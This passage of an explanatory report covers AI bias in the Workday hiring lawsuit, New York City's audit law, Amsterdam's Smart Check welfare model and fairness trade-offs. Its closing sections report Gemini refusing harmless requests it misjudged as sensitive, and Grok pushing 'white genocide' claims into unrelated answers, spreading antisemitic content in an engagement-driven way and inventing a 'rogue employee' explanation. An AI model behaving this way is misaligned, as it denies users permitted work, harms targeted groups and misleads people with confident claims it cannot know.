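Lin also asked Workday's lawyer about a hypothetical vendor that knowingly sells a tool that screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college, to employers who don't know it does this. The lawyer conceded that nobody could sue an employer for intentional discrimination unless the employer knew about the screening. Lin reasoned that without liability for agents, nobody would be held responsible for the intentional discrimination in that case.

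Mobley lost on other points. The court ruled that Workday was not an employment agency, because he had found the vacancies himself. It also rejected his claims of intentional discrimination, since knowing that a tool has unequal effects is not the same as intending them.

The disparate impact claims survived largely because of the number and timing of Mobley's rejections, which are enough to start a case but would be poor proof at trial. Columbus' BIN 1230 (2026) gives figures that the plaintiffs took from a Workday witness. In 2024, employers received more than 356 million applications through the system and made more than 27 million offers, or about one offer for every 13 applications. If each of Mobley's applications had had that average chance, fewer than one person in 2,000 would fail 100 times in a row. But someone with a 2% chance each time would fail 100 times in a row about 13% of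 the time, even without discrimination. Only a comparison across many applicants could distinguish discrimination from ordinary low odds.

### More than 15,000 people join the age claim

In May 2025 Lin allowed Mobley to invite others to join his age claim as a collective action, in which people take part only if they sign up. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) covers people aged 40 and over who applied through Workday's platform since 24 September 2020 and did not receive an "employment recommendation". Three things must be true of a member's application:

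- Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened it.
- The result was not a recommendation to hire.
- The employer received that result, or Workday rejected the application automatically.

One of the tools in question, Candidate Skills Match, extracts skills from the job posting and the application and rates the match as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". It can also report that a score is pending or that it was unable to give one. A "low" score could count as a refusal to recommend. Lin left the parties to discuss whether a "good" or "fair" score could too.

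Workday objected that it does not recommend anyone, that each employer decides whether to switch the tool on, and that the applicants had different qualifications. Lin answered that the members shared the question of whether the system put people over 40 at a disadvantage. An applicant who would not have got the job anyway can still seek an order to stop an unfair selection process, although she may not be entitled to damages.

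The standard for preliminary certification was low. *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), a guide from the law firm Seyfarth, correctly notes that the court gave more weight to Mobley's description of the products than to Workday's evidence, but this is normal at that stage. The only effect of preliminary certification is that potential members receive notice, and the defendant can ask the judge to break up the collective once both sides have gathered evidence.

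Workday warned that the notice might reach hundreds of millions of people, because employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in the period. Lin replied that the breadth of the alleged discrimination was no reason to keep people from hearing about the case. In July 2025 she added applicants whom the AI features of HiredScore, a company Workday bought in 2024, had scored or screened. People had until 7 March 2026 to join, according to KCCR's *Federal Court Authorizes Notice in Lawsuit Challenging AI Hiring Software*, and more than 15,000 did.

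### The rulings of 2026 on age and on California law

Workday next argued that the age law lets employees, but not applicants, bring disparate impact claims. HR Dive (2026) reports that Lin rejected this argument on 6 March 2026. Workday had cited Congress's failure to pass an amendment covering applicants, and a 2024 Supreme Court decision that ended courts' duty to defer to federal agencies on ambiguous statutes. Lin replied that the earlier ruling she relied on had not depended on such deference. She also found the long-held view of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency for job discrimination, persuasive on its merits.

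In *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, employment lawyer Heather Bussing calls Workday's arguments "sketchy" and suspects a strategy of delay. But the full benches of two federal appeals courts, for the Seventh and Eleventh Circuits, have read the age law as Workday does. Those courts cover states including Illinois and Florida, and their rulings do not bind a court in California. Chang (2026) reports that Workday asked on 27 March for permission to appeal early on this point. If a higher court agrees with Workday, the federal age claims could fail regardless of how the software performs.

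A ruling of 22 June 2026 gave the plaintiffs a second legal basis for their claims, California's Fair Employment and Housing Act. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that the act can apply to applicants who live outside California, because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its headquarters there. Under the act, Workday would be liable for its own conduct, and the plaintiffs would not first have to prove that a particular employer broke the law.

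Lin also let one plaintiff, a cancer survivor with asthma, pursue a disability claim. Lin had dismissed that claim in March because the complaint did not explain how software could detect those conditions. The new version alleged that medical leave and gaps in employment could serve as signs of illness. Lin dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants, and a theory that Workday was liable because it used the same tools to hire its own staff, since she had not given permission to add either.

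### Workday's defence and the missing data

Workday denies the allegations. It told HR Dive that its tools "don't make hiring decisions in California or anywhere else", that customers control their own hiring, and that the technology looks at qualifications, not race, age or disability. The last point is a stronger defence against a charge of intentional discrimination than against one of disparate impact, because software can disadvantage a racial group without using race as an input, as the health-risk software that Obermeyer and colleagues studied did.

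In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify the race, sex, age and disability claims as class actions, which can cover people who have not signed up. On 10 November Workday opposed that request and asked her to break up the age collective. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes both filings. The three features at issue are Candidate Skills Match and two HiredScore products: Spotlight, which measures how well an application fits a vacancy, and Fetch, which finds past applicants for recruiters. Workday says that two companies built these tools on different data, and that no evidence shows the tools scored most of the 15,000 people.

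The same filings contain a comparison that could hurt the plaintiffs. Their declarations describe applications to 112 employers that had switched on at least one of the features and to nearly 500 that had not. Workday says they report rejection or silence from both groups. If so, a rejection through Workday's platform is weak evidence that AI caused it. But most applications to any employer end in rejection or silence, so the useful comparison is whether older applicants did relatively worse where the features were on.

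Nobody has been able to make that comparison in public. Workday says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data they obtained contain no ages, and that the expert declined to give an opinion on causation. In 2025 Lin had suggested using graduation years as a substitute for age. But Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that on 29 May 2026 Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant records, because it had no right to obtain them from the customers on demand. Some of those customers had told the plaintiffs to get the records from Workday.

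Beeler also ruled that the results of Workday's own bias tests were privileged. Workday's lawyers had selected the data, the purpose was legal advice, and the company had not given the data to a regulator. Workday can therefore tell the public that it tests its products rigorously without showing what the tests found. But she ordered it to produce documents on the make-up of its workforce, since it uses the same tools for its own hiring.

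Lin will hear both November disputes on 9 March 2027. If she breaks up the collective, its members could still sue individually, but few people would pay for an expert statistical analysis over one lost job.

### The federal retreat and the state rules

Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) notes that the EEOC backed Mobley. In a 2024 brief, the federal agency argued that a company like Workday could be liable. In January 2025, after the change of administration, it removed its guidance on AI and discrimination from its website.

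In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which told federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate impact rules and aimed to eliminate such liability "to the maximum degree possible". The order's reasoning is that employers who fear being sued over unequal figures will choose people by race to even the figures out. That is a real risk if unequal figures alone can lose a case. The second step of a disparate impact case is meant to prevent this by letting the employer show that its method is necessary for the job, though doing so may be costly. In September 2025 the EEOC told its staff to close pending complaints that rested only on disparate impact.

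None of this ended the Workday case. A president's orders to agencies can't repeal a statute, so private plaintiffs can still sue under Title VII and the age discrimination law. Someone with a Title VII claim must complain to the EEOC first, but can go to court once the agency closes the file. The retreat matters most to people who can't find a lawyer and whose claims the EEOC might have investigated or taken to court.

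Several states now have their own rules. California's regulations, in force since October 2025, confirm that the state's discrimination law covers automated hiring tools. They treat a company that screens applicants for an employer as the employer's agent, and require employers to keep the data from such tools for four years. A court can also consider whether the employer tested for bias, and how well.

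An amendment to the Illinois Human Rights Act took effect on 1 January 2026. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) explains that the amendment bars employers from using AI in employment decisions where it has a discriminatory effect. The amendment also forbids them to use postcodes as a stand-in for a protected group, and requires them to disclose their use of AI to people. In Connecticut, since October 2026, an employer can't defend itself against a discrimination claim by saying that an automated tool was responsible.

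### Are applicant scores consumer reports?

*Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, filed in California in January 2026, is based on a different kind of law. Eightfold sells software that ranks job candidates. According to HR Dive, the plaintiffs allege that the company gathered personal information from unverified outside sources and scored people on their "likelihood of success" without their knowledge or consent. Eightfold has denied scraping social media and says it uses data from candidates and its customers.

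The plaintiffs rely on the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, which Congress passed to control credit bureaux, and on a similar California law. Under the federal act, a "consumer report" can be any communication about someone's character, reputation or personal characteristics that a reporting agency supplies for use in deciding whether to employ them. The act already covers background checks on job applicants.

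If Eightfold's scores are consumer reports, employers that use them must tell applicants and get their written permission. Before rejecting an applicant because of a score, an employer must give her a copy of the report and a summary of her rights. She can then dispute errors, and Eightfold has to investigate. A woman whose profile wrongly leaves out three years of work would learn about the mistake in time to dispute it.

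The difficult question is whether Eightfold is a reporting agency. The act defines one as a business that regularly assembles or evaluates information about people to supply reports to others. The plaintiffs can argue that ranking applicants is such an evaluation. A vendor can reply that employers are free to assess their own applicants' résumés, and that supplying software for this doesn't make the vendor a reporting agency. The source of the information is likely to matter a great deal, because the vendor's argument is plausible if the software reads only what the applicant sent, but much less so if the vendor adds facts from elsewhere.

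The plaintiffs don't have to show that Eightfold treats any group worse, so they avoid the shortage of data that has held up the case against Workday. A win would give applicants a right to see and correct their scores, but it would not establish that the scores are fair.

### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City began enforcing Local Law 144 on 5 July 2023. An employer may use an automated employment decision tool in the city only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates in advance that it will use the tool.

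The audit's central figure is the impact ratio, which is the selection rate of one group divided by the selection rate of the group that does best. Suppose a tool selects 400 of 1,000 applicants in one group and 280 of 1,000 in another. The selection rates are 0.40 and 0.28, and the impact ratio of the second group is

0.28 / 0.40 = 0.70.

The 80% rule, also called the four-fifths rule, would flag this result. The second group would need at least 320 selections to reach 0.80. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.70, or even 0.30, has complied with the law and may keep using the tool, although it may have given rejected applicants the first step of a claim under Title VII.

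The four-fifths rule is only a rough guide. If an employer picks 4 of 10 men and 3 of 10 women, the ratio is 0.75, below the 0.80 threshold, yet picking one more woman would have made the rates equal. If it picks 40,000 of 100,000 men and 36,000 of 100,000 women, the ratio is 0.90, but the difference is far too large to be due to chance and affects thousands of people. Courts therefore also look at statistical tests. On a platform as large as Workday's, a ratio above 0.80 could still support a claim.

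Many tools give each candidate a score and leave the employer to choose the cut-off. For these tools, the city's rules measure the share of each group that scores above the median for all candidates. This can hide a gap among the highest scorers. Suppose 500 of 1,000 men and 500 of 1,000 women score above the median, so the published ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 1.00. If the employer interviews only the 100 highest scorers, and 70 of them are men, the same ratio for interviews is 30 / 70, or 0.43.

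Few employers published anything in the law's first months. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers, where they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The rules cover a tool only if it replaces human judgement or outweighs every other factor in the decision, and each employer decides whether its own tool qualifies. An outsider who finds no audit therefore can't tell whether the employer uses no such tool, believes its tool is exempt, or has ignored the law.

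In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the first two years of enforcement by the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection and called the enforcement "ineffective". Mills lists misrouted complaints and superficial checks of the published audits as the main failings. The department had looked at 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies.

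The department has since agreed to carry out most of the recommendations. The penalties are modest for a large company: up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one. Each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation, so using an unaudited tool for 30 days could cost up to $44,000.

### What a lawsuit and a published audit can reveal

After more than three years of *Mobley v. Workday*, the public still doesn't have selection rates by group. A good audit under Local Law 144 would supply them every year, without anyone having to suspect discrimination first. That matters because many applicants don't know when an employer has used one of these tools, which experts think is partly why lawsuits over them have been rare, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026).

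The city requires figures only for sex, race and ethnicity, and their combinations. An audit could therefore show perfect ratios for a tool that rejected nearly everyone over 40, or everyone with a gap in their work history for medical treatment. Age and disability are central to the claims against Workday. An audit may also pool the records of several employers that use the same tool, so the average can hide a bad result at one of them.

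A ratio also doesn't show what caused the difference. The 0.70 in the example might come from a faulty tool, a genuine job requirement, or an advertisement that attracted less qualified people from one group. In a lawsuit, each side can investigate the cause by questioning witnesses under oath and demanding documents, and the employer has to justify its method. In the Workday case, that process has already revealed the labels that Candidate Skills Match gives to applicants and the number of applications the system handles. However, the process is slow and excludes material the court considers privileged.

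Lawsuits and mandatory audits can also work against each other. A company that publishes a poor ratio gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue, so it has a reason to decide that its tool falls outside Local Law 144. Maatman and colleagues advise companies to run their bias tests under the direction of lawyers so that the results stay confidential. The rules in California and Connecticut give employers a reason to disclose their results, because they let an employer offer its testing as evidence in its favour, which will probably require disclosure.

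## Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair welfare fraud model

According to *AI Debris* (2026), the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning model from 2013 to 2019 to pick out childcare benefit applications that might be fraudulent. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic machines* (2021) reports that the authority suspended the benefits of parents the model selected and investigated them. Nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants, faced false accusations of fraud. Families fell into debt, some of them into poverty, and the entire Dutch government resigned over the affair in 2021.

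Other Dutch systems for detecting welfare fraud had failed. In February 2020 a court in The Hague stopped SyRI, a national system. According to *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (2025), the court held that the law behind it did not strike a fair balance between catching fraud and respecting privacy. Lighthouse Reports (2023) obtained and examined Rotterdam's model, which used 315 inputs, including age, gender and language skills. Amsterdam had once scored applicants on crude risk factors such as their neighbourhood, education and gender.

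Amsterdam began designing a replacement, Smart Check, in 2019, and wanted it to be fair and open to inspection. When Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, asked for the code and documents in January 2023, the city handed them over at once. The city could not legally share personal data, so it later ran the journalists' tests on that data itself. Lighthouse published the results in June 2025 with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. The public therefore knows far more about Smart Check than about the hiring tools in the Workday case.

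### What Smart Check did

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker checks the application for irregularities and can pass it to investigators, who may demand bank statements, summon the applicant or visit their home unannounced. Payments may be delayed in the meantime. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), which reproduces the MIT Technology Review article. The city's model, Smart Check, was meant to take over the caseworker's first screening. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find errors in a higher share of cases. It projected savings of €2.4 million a year.

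Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, a model that adds up separate contributions from its inputs, so an official can see how much an applicant's assets, for example, raised or lowered her score. It had 15 inputs, including past benefits, assets and the number of addresses on file. The designers left out gender, nationality, age and postcodes. An application that scored above 0.56 went forward for investigation. The city's entry in a public register, Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, describes three human steps after that. One employee checked whether the application deserved investigation, another investigated it, and a third made the decision.

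The training data came from 3,400 past investigations. The model learned to predict whether city staff would judge an application "investigation-worthy", rather than whether it was fraudulent. The city admitted that this labelling was open to subjective interpretation. Any prejudice in the staff's judgements could pass into the model.

The training data also overrepresented cases labelled "investigation-worthy". They made up more than half of the data, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the people they dealt with.

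### The Participation Council's objections

The city consulted its data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte, and all of them approved the plan. The Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 people that included welfare recipients and their advocates, opposed it. The Smart Check team presented the plan to the council in late 2021. In March 2022 the council advised the city to stop, writing that the experiment "affects the fundamental rights of citizens and should be discontinued".

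Openresearch.amsterdam, which carries the city's own account of the project, lists three objections from the council. The council thought it discriminatory to treat characteristics such as age as signs of fraud. It considered the use of everyone's personal data disproportionate, since only around 3% of applications were fraudulent. It also objected that the city was applying algorithms to residents' data without transparency or democratic control.

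The city responded by removing age and some other variables, which addressed part of the first objection but neither of the other two. The team had been working on Smart Check for years before the elected city council first heard about it in March 2023, the month the pilot was due to begin.

The 3% figure is a little misleading as a measure of what Smart Check could find, because the model also looked for honest mistakes, which could leave people with debts when the city reclaimed the money. But the council's point that the model would score every applicant, when most had done nothing wrong, doesn't depend on the exact figure.

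### Choosing a measure of fairness

Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes how the original model treated Dutch and non-Dutch applicants on four measures.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| People flagged, as a share of the group | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| People wrongly flagged, as a share of the group (false positive share) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
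| People wrongly flagged, as a share of those who did not need investigating (false positive rate) | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| People wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged (1 − precision) | 39.6% | 33.3% |

By most of these measures, the model was biased against non-Dutch applicants. But flags on Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrong, so precision alone would have suggested the opposite bias.

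The city chose the false positive share because it reasoned that needless investigations do harm and that each group should bear an equal part of that burden. It rejected precision, which it saw as measuring the model's efficiency more than its effect on vulnerable groups.

The choice is defensible, but it doesn't guarantee equal treatment of people who have done nothing wrong. The figures in the table imply that 47% of the Dutch applicants and 60% of the non-Dutch applicants were investigation-worthy, which leaves 53% and 40% with nothing to investigate. If the city had wrongly flagged exactly 10% of all applicants in each group, a Dutch applicant with nothing to investigate would have had a 19% chance of being flagged, and a non-Dutch applicant a 25% chance.

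In May 2022 the team ran the model on about a year of recent applications. Staff then reinvestigated the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch ones, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. Men were 14% more likely to be wrongly flagged than women.

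The city also tested its caseworkers, which organisations rarely do before they replace people with a model. Unlike the model's errors, the caseworkers' errors affected women and Dutch nationals more often.

### Why fairness measures conflict

The argument over these measures began in 2016 with COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that among defendants who did not reoffend, Black people were nearly twice as likely as white people to have been rated high-risk. The developer, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk rating was equally accurate for both groups, and both sides' figures were correct.

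Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed why. Let *p* be the share of a group with the trait sought, which for COMPAS is reoffending and for Smart Check is an application that needs investigating. The miss rate is the share of people with the trait whom the system fails to flag. In any group,

false positive rate = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − precision) / precision] × (1 − miss rate).

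The formula comes from counting the people flagged. If a share *p* of the group has the trait, the system correctly flags *p* × (1 − miss rate) of the group. For each correct flag there are (1 − precision) / precision wrong ones. Multiplying the two gives the share of the whole group that is wrongly flagged, and dividing that by 1 − *p* gives the share of people without the trait who are wrongly flagged.

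In a hypothetical example, a model has a precision of 0.6 and a miss rate of 0.4 in each of two groups of 1,000 benefit claims. In the first group, 300 claims contain an error, so *p* is 0.3. The model finds 180 of them. Since these make up 60% of its flags, it must have flagged 300 claims in total. The other 120 flags are wrong, which gives a false positive rate of 17.1% among the 700 correct claims. In the second group, 100 claims contain an error. The model finds 60 of them and wrongly flags 40 of the 900 correct claims, a false positive rate of 4.4%.

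The model is equally accurate in both groups by two reasonable standards, but people in the first group who have made no error are almost four times as likely to be flagged as those in the second. Amsterdam's chosen measure also differs between the groups, at 12% of the first and 4% of the second. The designer could lower the first group's false positive rate to 4.4% without changing the precision, but the model would then miss 84% of that group's errors.

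In the Florida COMPAS records that Chouldechova analysed, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. Because these rates differed, COMPAS could not have equal precision, equal false positive rates and equal miss rates for both groups at the same time.

The formula takes *p* as given, but in Amsterdam *p* depended on the judgement of staff. If they were too quick to label migrants' applications worth investigating, the real difference between the groups was smaller than the data suggested. The measures the city was trying to reconcile might then have been closer together than they appeared.

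A designer can narrow several fairness gaps together, even though Chouldechova's result rules out equality on all the measures at once when *p* differs. Lighthouse Reports therefore overstate the problem when they compare it to a game of whack-a-mole, in which reducing bias by one definition always increases it by another. If Amsterdam had cancelled one in five of the non-Dutch flags at random, for example, the gaps in the first three rows of the table would all have shrunk, and the gap in the fourth would have stayed about the same. But the city would have caught fewer errors, and it would have had to treat applicants differently because of their nationality, which Dutch law generally forbids. The trade-offs are therefore partly with accuracy and the law, not just between definitions of fairness.

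### Reweighting the training data

The team knew it had to correct the bias or the city would cancel the project. It chose reweighting, which makes some training cases count for more than others. Among the cases that warranted investigation, the team gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to people with a non-Western one. Among the cases that didn't, it did the opposite.

Suppose the data contain 100 Western applicants, 40 of whom warrant investigation, and 100 non-Western applicants, 60 of whom do. A standard method is to weight the applicants so that both groups match the overall average of 50. Each of the 40 Western applicants then counts as 1.25 and each of the 60 non-Western applicants as about 0.83. The other applicants are weighted to total 50 in each group too. In the weighted data, nationality no longer predicts who warrants investigation, so the model is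 less likely to rely on inputs that correlate with nationality.

After the correction, Western and non-Western applicants had almost the same share of false positives on the test data, and the model appeared 20% more accurate than caseworkers in the city's internal tests. But the gap in precision between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants grew, as did the gap between full-time parents and people without children, a comparison the city had not made. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that correcting for migration background overall could still leave the model unfair to migrant women, or to those in certain parts of the city.

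Reweighting often gives good results on recorded data. Alcarva (2026), in *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance*, tested it on 20,000 loan applications from a lender in southern Europe. Reweighting raised the impact ratio for a disadvantaged group to 0.85, compared with 0.67 for an ordinary statistical model and 0.58 for a neural network, with little loss of accuracy. Amsterdam also tested its reweighted model on new applicants.

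### The live pilot

The pilot ran in the spring and summer of 2023 and covered nearly 1,600 applications. This time a flag could lead to a real investigation.

Smart Check flagged more people than the city expected, and it was hardly any better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved a closer look. The bias also returned in the opposite direction, with women 22% more likely to be wrongly flagged than men, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones. Lighthouse also found that applicants with children were at a disadvantage.

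The model probably flagged too many applicants because more than half of the cases in its training data were worth investigating. That would have made its scores too high for ordinary applicants, putting too many of them above the cut-off of 0.56. Raising the cut-off would have been easy. The team could also have foreseen the problem, since it knew how the training cases differed from the people who normally apply.

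The reversal of the bias is harder to explain, and some of it may have been chance. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 61 women and 50 men. The gap would be 22%, but a gap at least that large would occur more than a quarter of the time even if the model treated men and women alike. A pilot of this size could reveal a very large bias but not rule out a moderate one.

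This fits the city's own verdict on Openresearch.amsterdam that the bias analysis was inconclusive, because the evaluators could not determine whether the model had a discriminatory effect. But the city contradicts the journalists on performance, reporting that Smart Check seemed to do better than the old method and produced fewer false positives. The journalists' account is more detailed, but their figures also came from the city, which could not fully reproduce its earlier results when it reran the analysis. The model also replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so nobody could compare the two on the same applications, which weakens any claim that either did better in those months.

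The project's manager, Paul de Koning, wanted about another year of testing, but Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible, stopped the pilot in November 2023. The city had required that Smart Check not discriminate unintentionally, and the team could not say with certainty that it didn't. The city council agreed with the decision to stop in April 2024. The city put the cost at roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

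### Did good practice work, or was the project a mistake?

Amsterdam can be seen as an example of good practice that worked. The city checked for bias before anyone could be harmed, tested the model again under real conditions, and stopped it within months. The tax authority, by contrast, had used its childcare model for six years. Rotterdam told Lighthouse it had never run the code for testing its model for disproportionate flagging, and France's social security agency confirmed it had never audited its model for bias.

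This reading is a little generous to the city. During the pilot, Smart Check wrongly flagged some real applicants, who then faced investigations. Ending the pilot also did not make the process fair, because the city went back to caseworkers whose errors, by the city's own analysis, affected women and Dutch nationals more. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the model, told the journalists that this was "a bit like no decision". The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process, but by June 2025 it had postponed it several times.

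De Zwart and the Participation Council thought the city should never have started the project. In de Zwart's view, officials had used every tool that advocates of responsible AI recommend, including a human rights assessment, and still gone ahead with something that was "fundamentally a bad idea". He questioned whether a government may use data on past behaviour to judge what a person will do. He also suggested using the technology instead to find people who are entitled to welfare but don't apply for it.

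The pilot could not settle the disagreement between de Koning, who thought the faults could be fixed, and de Zwart, who would have opposed even a model without them. Many benefit recipients may share de Zwart's view. In a study of recipients' views on AI in welfare decisions, summarised in the Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?*, offering a right of appeal only slightly increased their trust and did not change their basic opposition.

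The evidence does favour the objectors on whether the model was useful enough. De Zwart advised the city in November 2023 that it had not shown enough benefit to justify the risk of automating unequal treatment. After four years of work, the city could claim only that Smart Check appeared to perform better, and the journalists found almost no improvement. A model that intrudes on every applicant needs a clearer benefit. This argument would not apply if the model were demonstrably better than caseworkers, and the choice between two imperfect processes would then be much harder. Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city, has ruled out another attempt to evaluate applicants with AI.

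### Other agencies since Smart Check

Dutch practice has moved away from the kind of correction Amsterdam tried. For *Algoritmes en Discriminatie*, a study for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, Weerts (2026) interviewed 14 data professionals in and around the Dutch public sector. All compared selection rates and, where possible, error rates between groups, but none used automatic debiasing methods, and several were reluctant to do so.

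Weerts argues that such methods usually fail because they equalise a number without establishing why it differed. A model may flag migrants more often because it has too little data on them, because past investigators were prejudiced, or because migrants make more mistakes on a form in their second language. Reweighting treats these causes alike, although each needs a different remedy. More data would help with the first and new labels with the second. For the third, the agency could explain the form better, which would leave it fewer mistakes to investigate.

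The cause is also difficult to establish from an agency's existing records. These usually contain outcomes only for people the agency chose to investigate, so nobody knows how many errors went unnoticed among the rest. Weerts recommends investigating a random sample, which Dutch agencies are increasingly doing. However, this subjects some people to an investigation without any reason to suspect them, and the sample has to be large if errors are rare.

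Selection by staff needs the same scrutiny as selection by a model. Weerts cites an audit of DUO, the agency that pays Dutch student grants. The audit found that staff had picked students with a non-European migration background for home visits six times as often as students of Dutch or other European origin.

Evaluations as thorough as Amsterdam's are still rare. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit that used five years of decisions from a public employment agency, notes that there is a lot of research on public-sector AI but comparatively few independent tests of systems in use. In June, Computer Weekly's *Amnesty calls for ban on AI risk-profiling systems* (2026) reported that Amnesty International wants governments to stop risk profiling altogether.

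In Britain, a member of parliament asked how many benefit claims AI models had referred for investigation since 2023, how many of those referrals had proved justified, and how the figures differed between protected groups. The reply of 22 October 2026, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), gave none of these figures and stated that the welfare department does not use AI or machine learning "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". Amsterdam might have been able to say the same of Smart Check, because an employee looked at each flagged application before an investigation began.

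## Political slant in chatbots and image generators

Amsterdam corrected its welfare model for a bias against non-Dutch applicants, but the model showed the opposite bias in the live pilot. Google had a similar but much more public failure in February 2024, when an adjustment meant to make its image generator more inclusive caused it to produce historically false images. Developers also use post-training and system prompts to steer what chatbots write about politics. The results can be just as hard to predict, and they are harder to measure than a gap in hiring rates.

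### Gemini's Vikings and Nazi soldiers

In early February 2024, Google added a feature to its Gemini app that could generate images of people. Within three weeks, users were sharing its pictures of Black Vikings and Black Nazi soldiers. Gizmodo (2024) reports that users also complained that it seemed to refuse to generate images of white people. Google switched off images of people on 22 February, and the next day Prabhakar Raghavan, the senior vice president responsible, published an explanation, *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*.

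Raghavan described two faults. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, since someone who asks for football players probably doesn't want them all to be of one ethnicity. But the tuning didn't allow for requests where a range was plainly wrong. The model had also become far more cautious than Google intended, and refused harmless requests that it misclassified as sensitive.

The first fault is easy to miss in testing. A request for "someone walking a dog" leaves the person's ethnicity open, so varied pictures are reasonable, whereas a request for a German soldier in 1943 mostly determines it. If Google's testers had checked only open-ended requests, the correction would have seemed completely successful. Raghavan promised extensive testing before the feature returned, but he would not promise that Gemini would never again produce embarrassing or offensive results.

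### Grok's remarks about South Africa

Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, replies publicly to users of his social network, X. On 14 May 2025 it began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in answer to unrelated questions. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* describes one case in which a user had asked about a baseball player's salary. South Africa's government says there is no evidence of persecution, according to The Star's *Musk's xAI updates Grok chatbot after 'white genocide' comments* (2025).

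In a statement reproduced by VentureBeat, xAI said that somebody had made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt of the Grok bot on X at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time. The change directed the bot to give a specific response on a political topic and bypassed the company's usual review. The prompt was part of every conversation with the bot, so a line about South Africa could affect replies on unrelated topics such as baseball.

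xAI did not name the person or publish the wording. Some users asked Grok who was responsible, and it blamed a "rogue employee", but a chatbot has no special knowledge of what happened inside the company that runs it. xAI had already blamed an employee for an unapproved change in February, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*.

The company promised to publish Grok's system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, prevent employees from changing the prompt without review, and have staff monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

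### The antisemitic posts of July 2025

In June, Musk objected to a Grok response that said right-wing political violence had been more frequent and deadly than left-wing violence since 2016. He accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" and promised to fix it. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports that an update on the first weekend of July added lines to the system prompt telling Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased, and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if they were well substantiated. By Tuesday 8 July, Grok was praising Hitler, calling itself "MechaHitler", and repeating stereotypes about people with Jewish surnames. xAI removed the line about political incorrectness that day and stopped the bot's text replies.

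Many people assumed that this line was the cause. xAI's own account, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), was different. At about 11 p.m. on 7 July, an update to code on which the X bot depended had accidentally brought back a set of old instructions. After experiments to find out which lines mattered, xAI blamed three:

- Grok should tell it like it is and be "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct".
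- It should understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in its response.
- It should reply "just like a human" and keep the exchange engaging.

According to xAI, these three lines led Grok to put engaging the user ahead of its other values and to reinforce whatever views were already in a thread, including hate speech. Matching the tone of a neo-Nazi thread meant writing like a neo-Nazi. The instructions were live for 16 hours. Two of them are ordinary advice for a social media bot, and a reviewer who read each line separately might well have approved them.

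The explanation fits the many posts in which users goaded Grok, but is less convincing for cases where it brought up Nazism unprompted. The software developer Ian Bicking, quoted by Willison (2025), doubted that the system prompt could be the whole cause, because a small change to the system prompt can't push other companies' models into racism and Nazism. On this view, training had made Grok unusually easy to corrupt.

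Willison found that the first of the three lines did not appear in any prompt xAI had published, so outsiders could not check. Less than two months earlier, xAI had promised to publish its prompts. Willison recommended that xAI update the public copy automatically whenever a new prompt went live.

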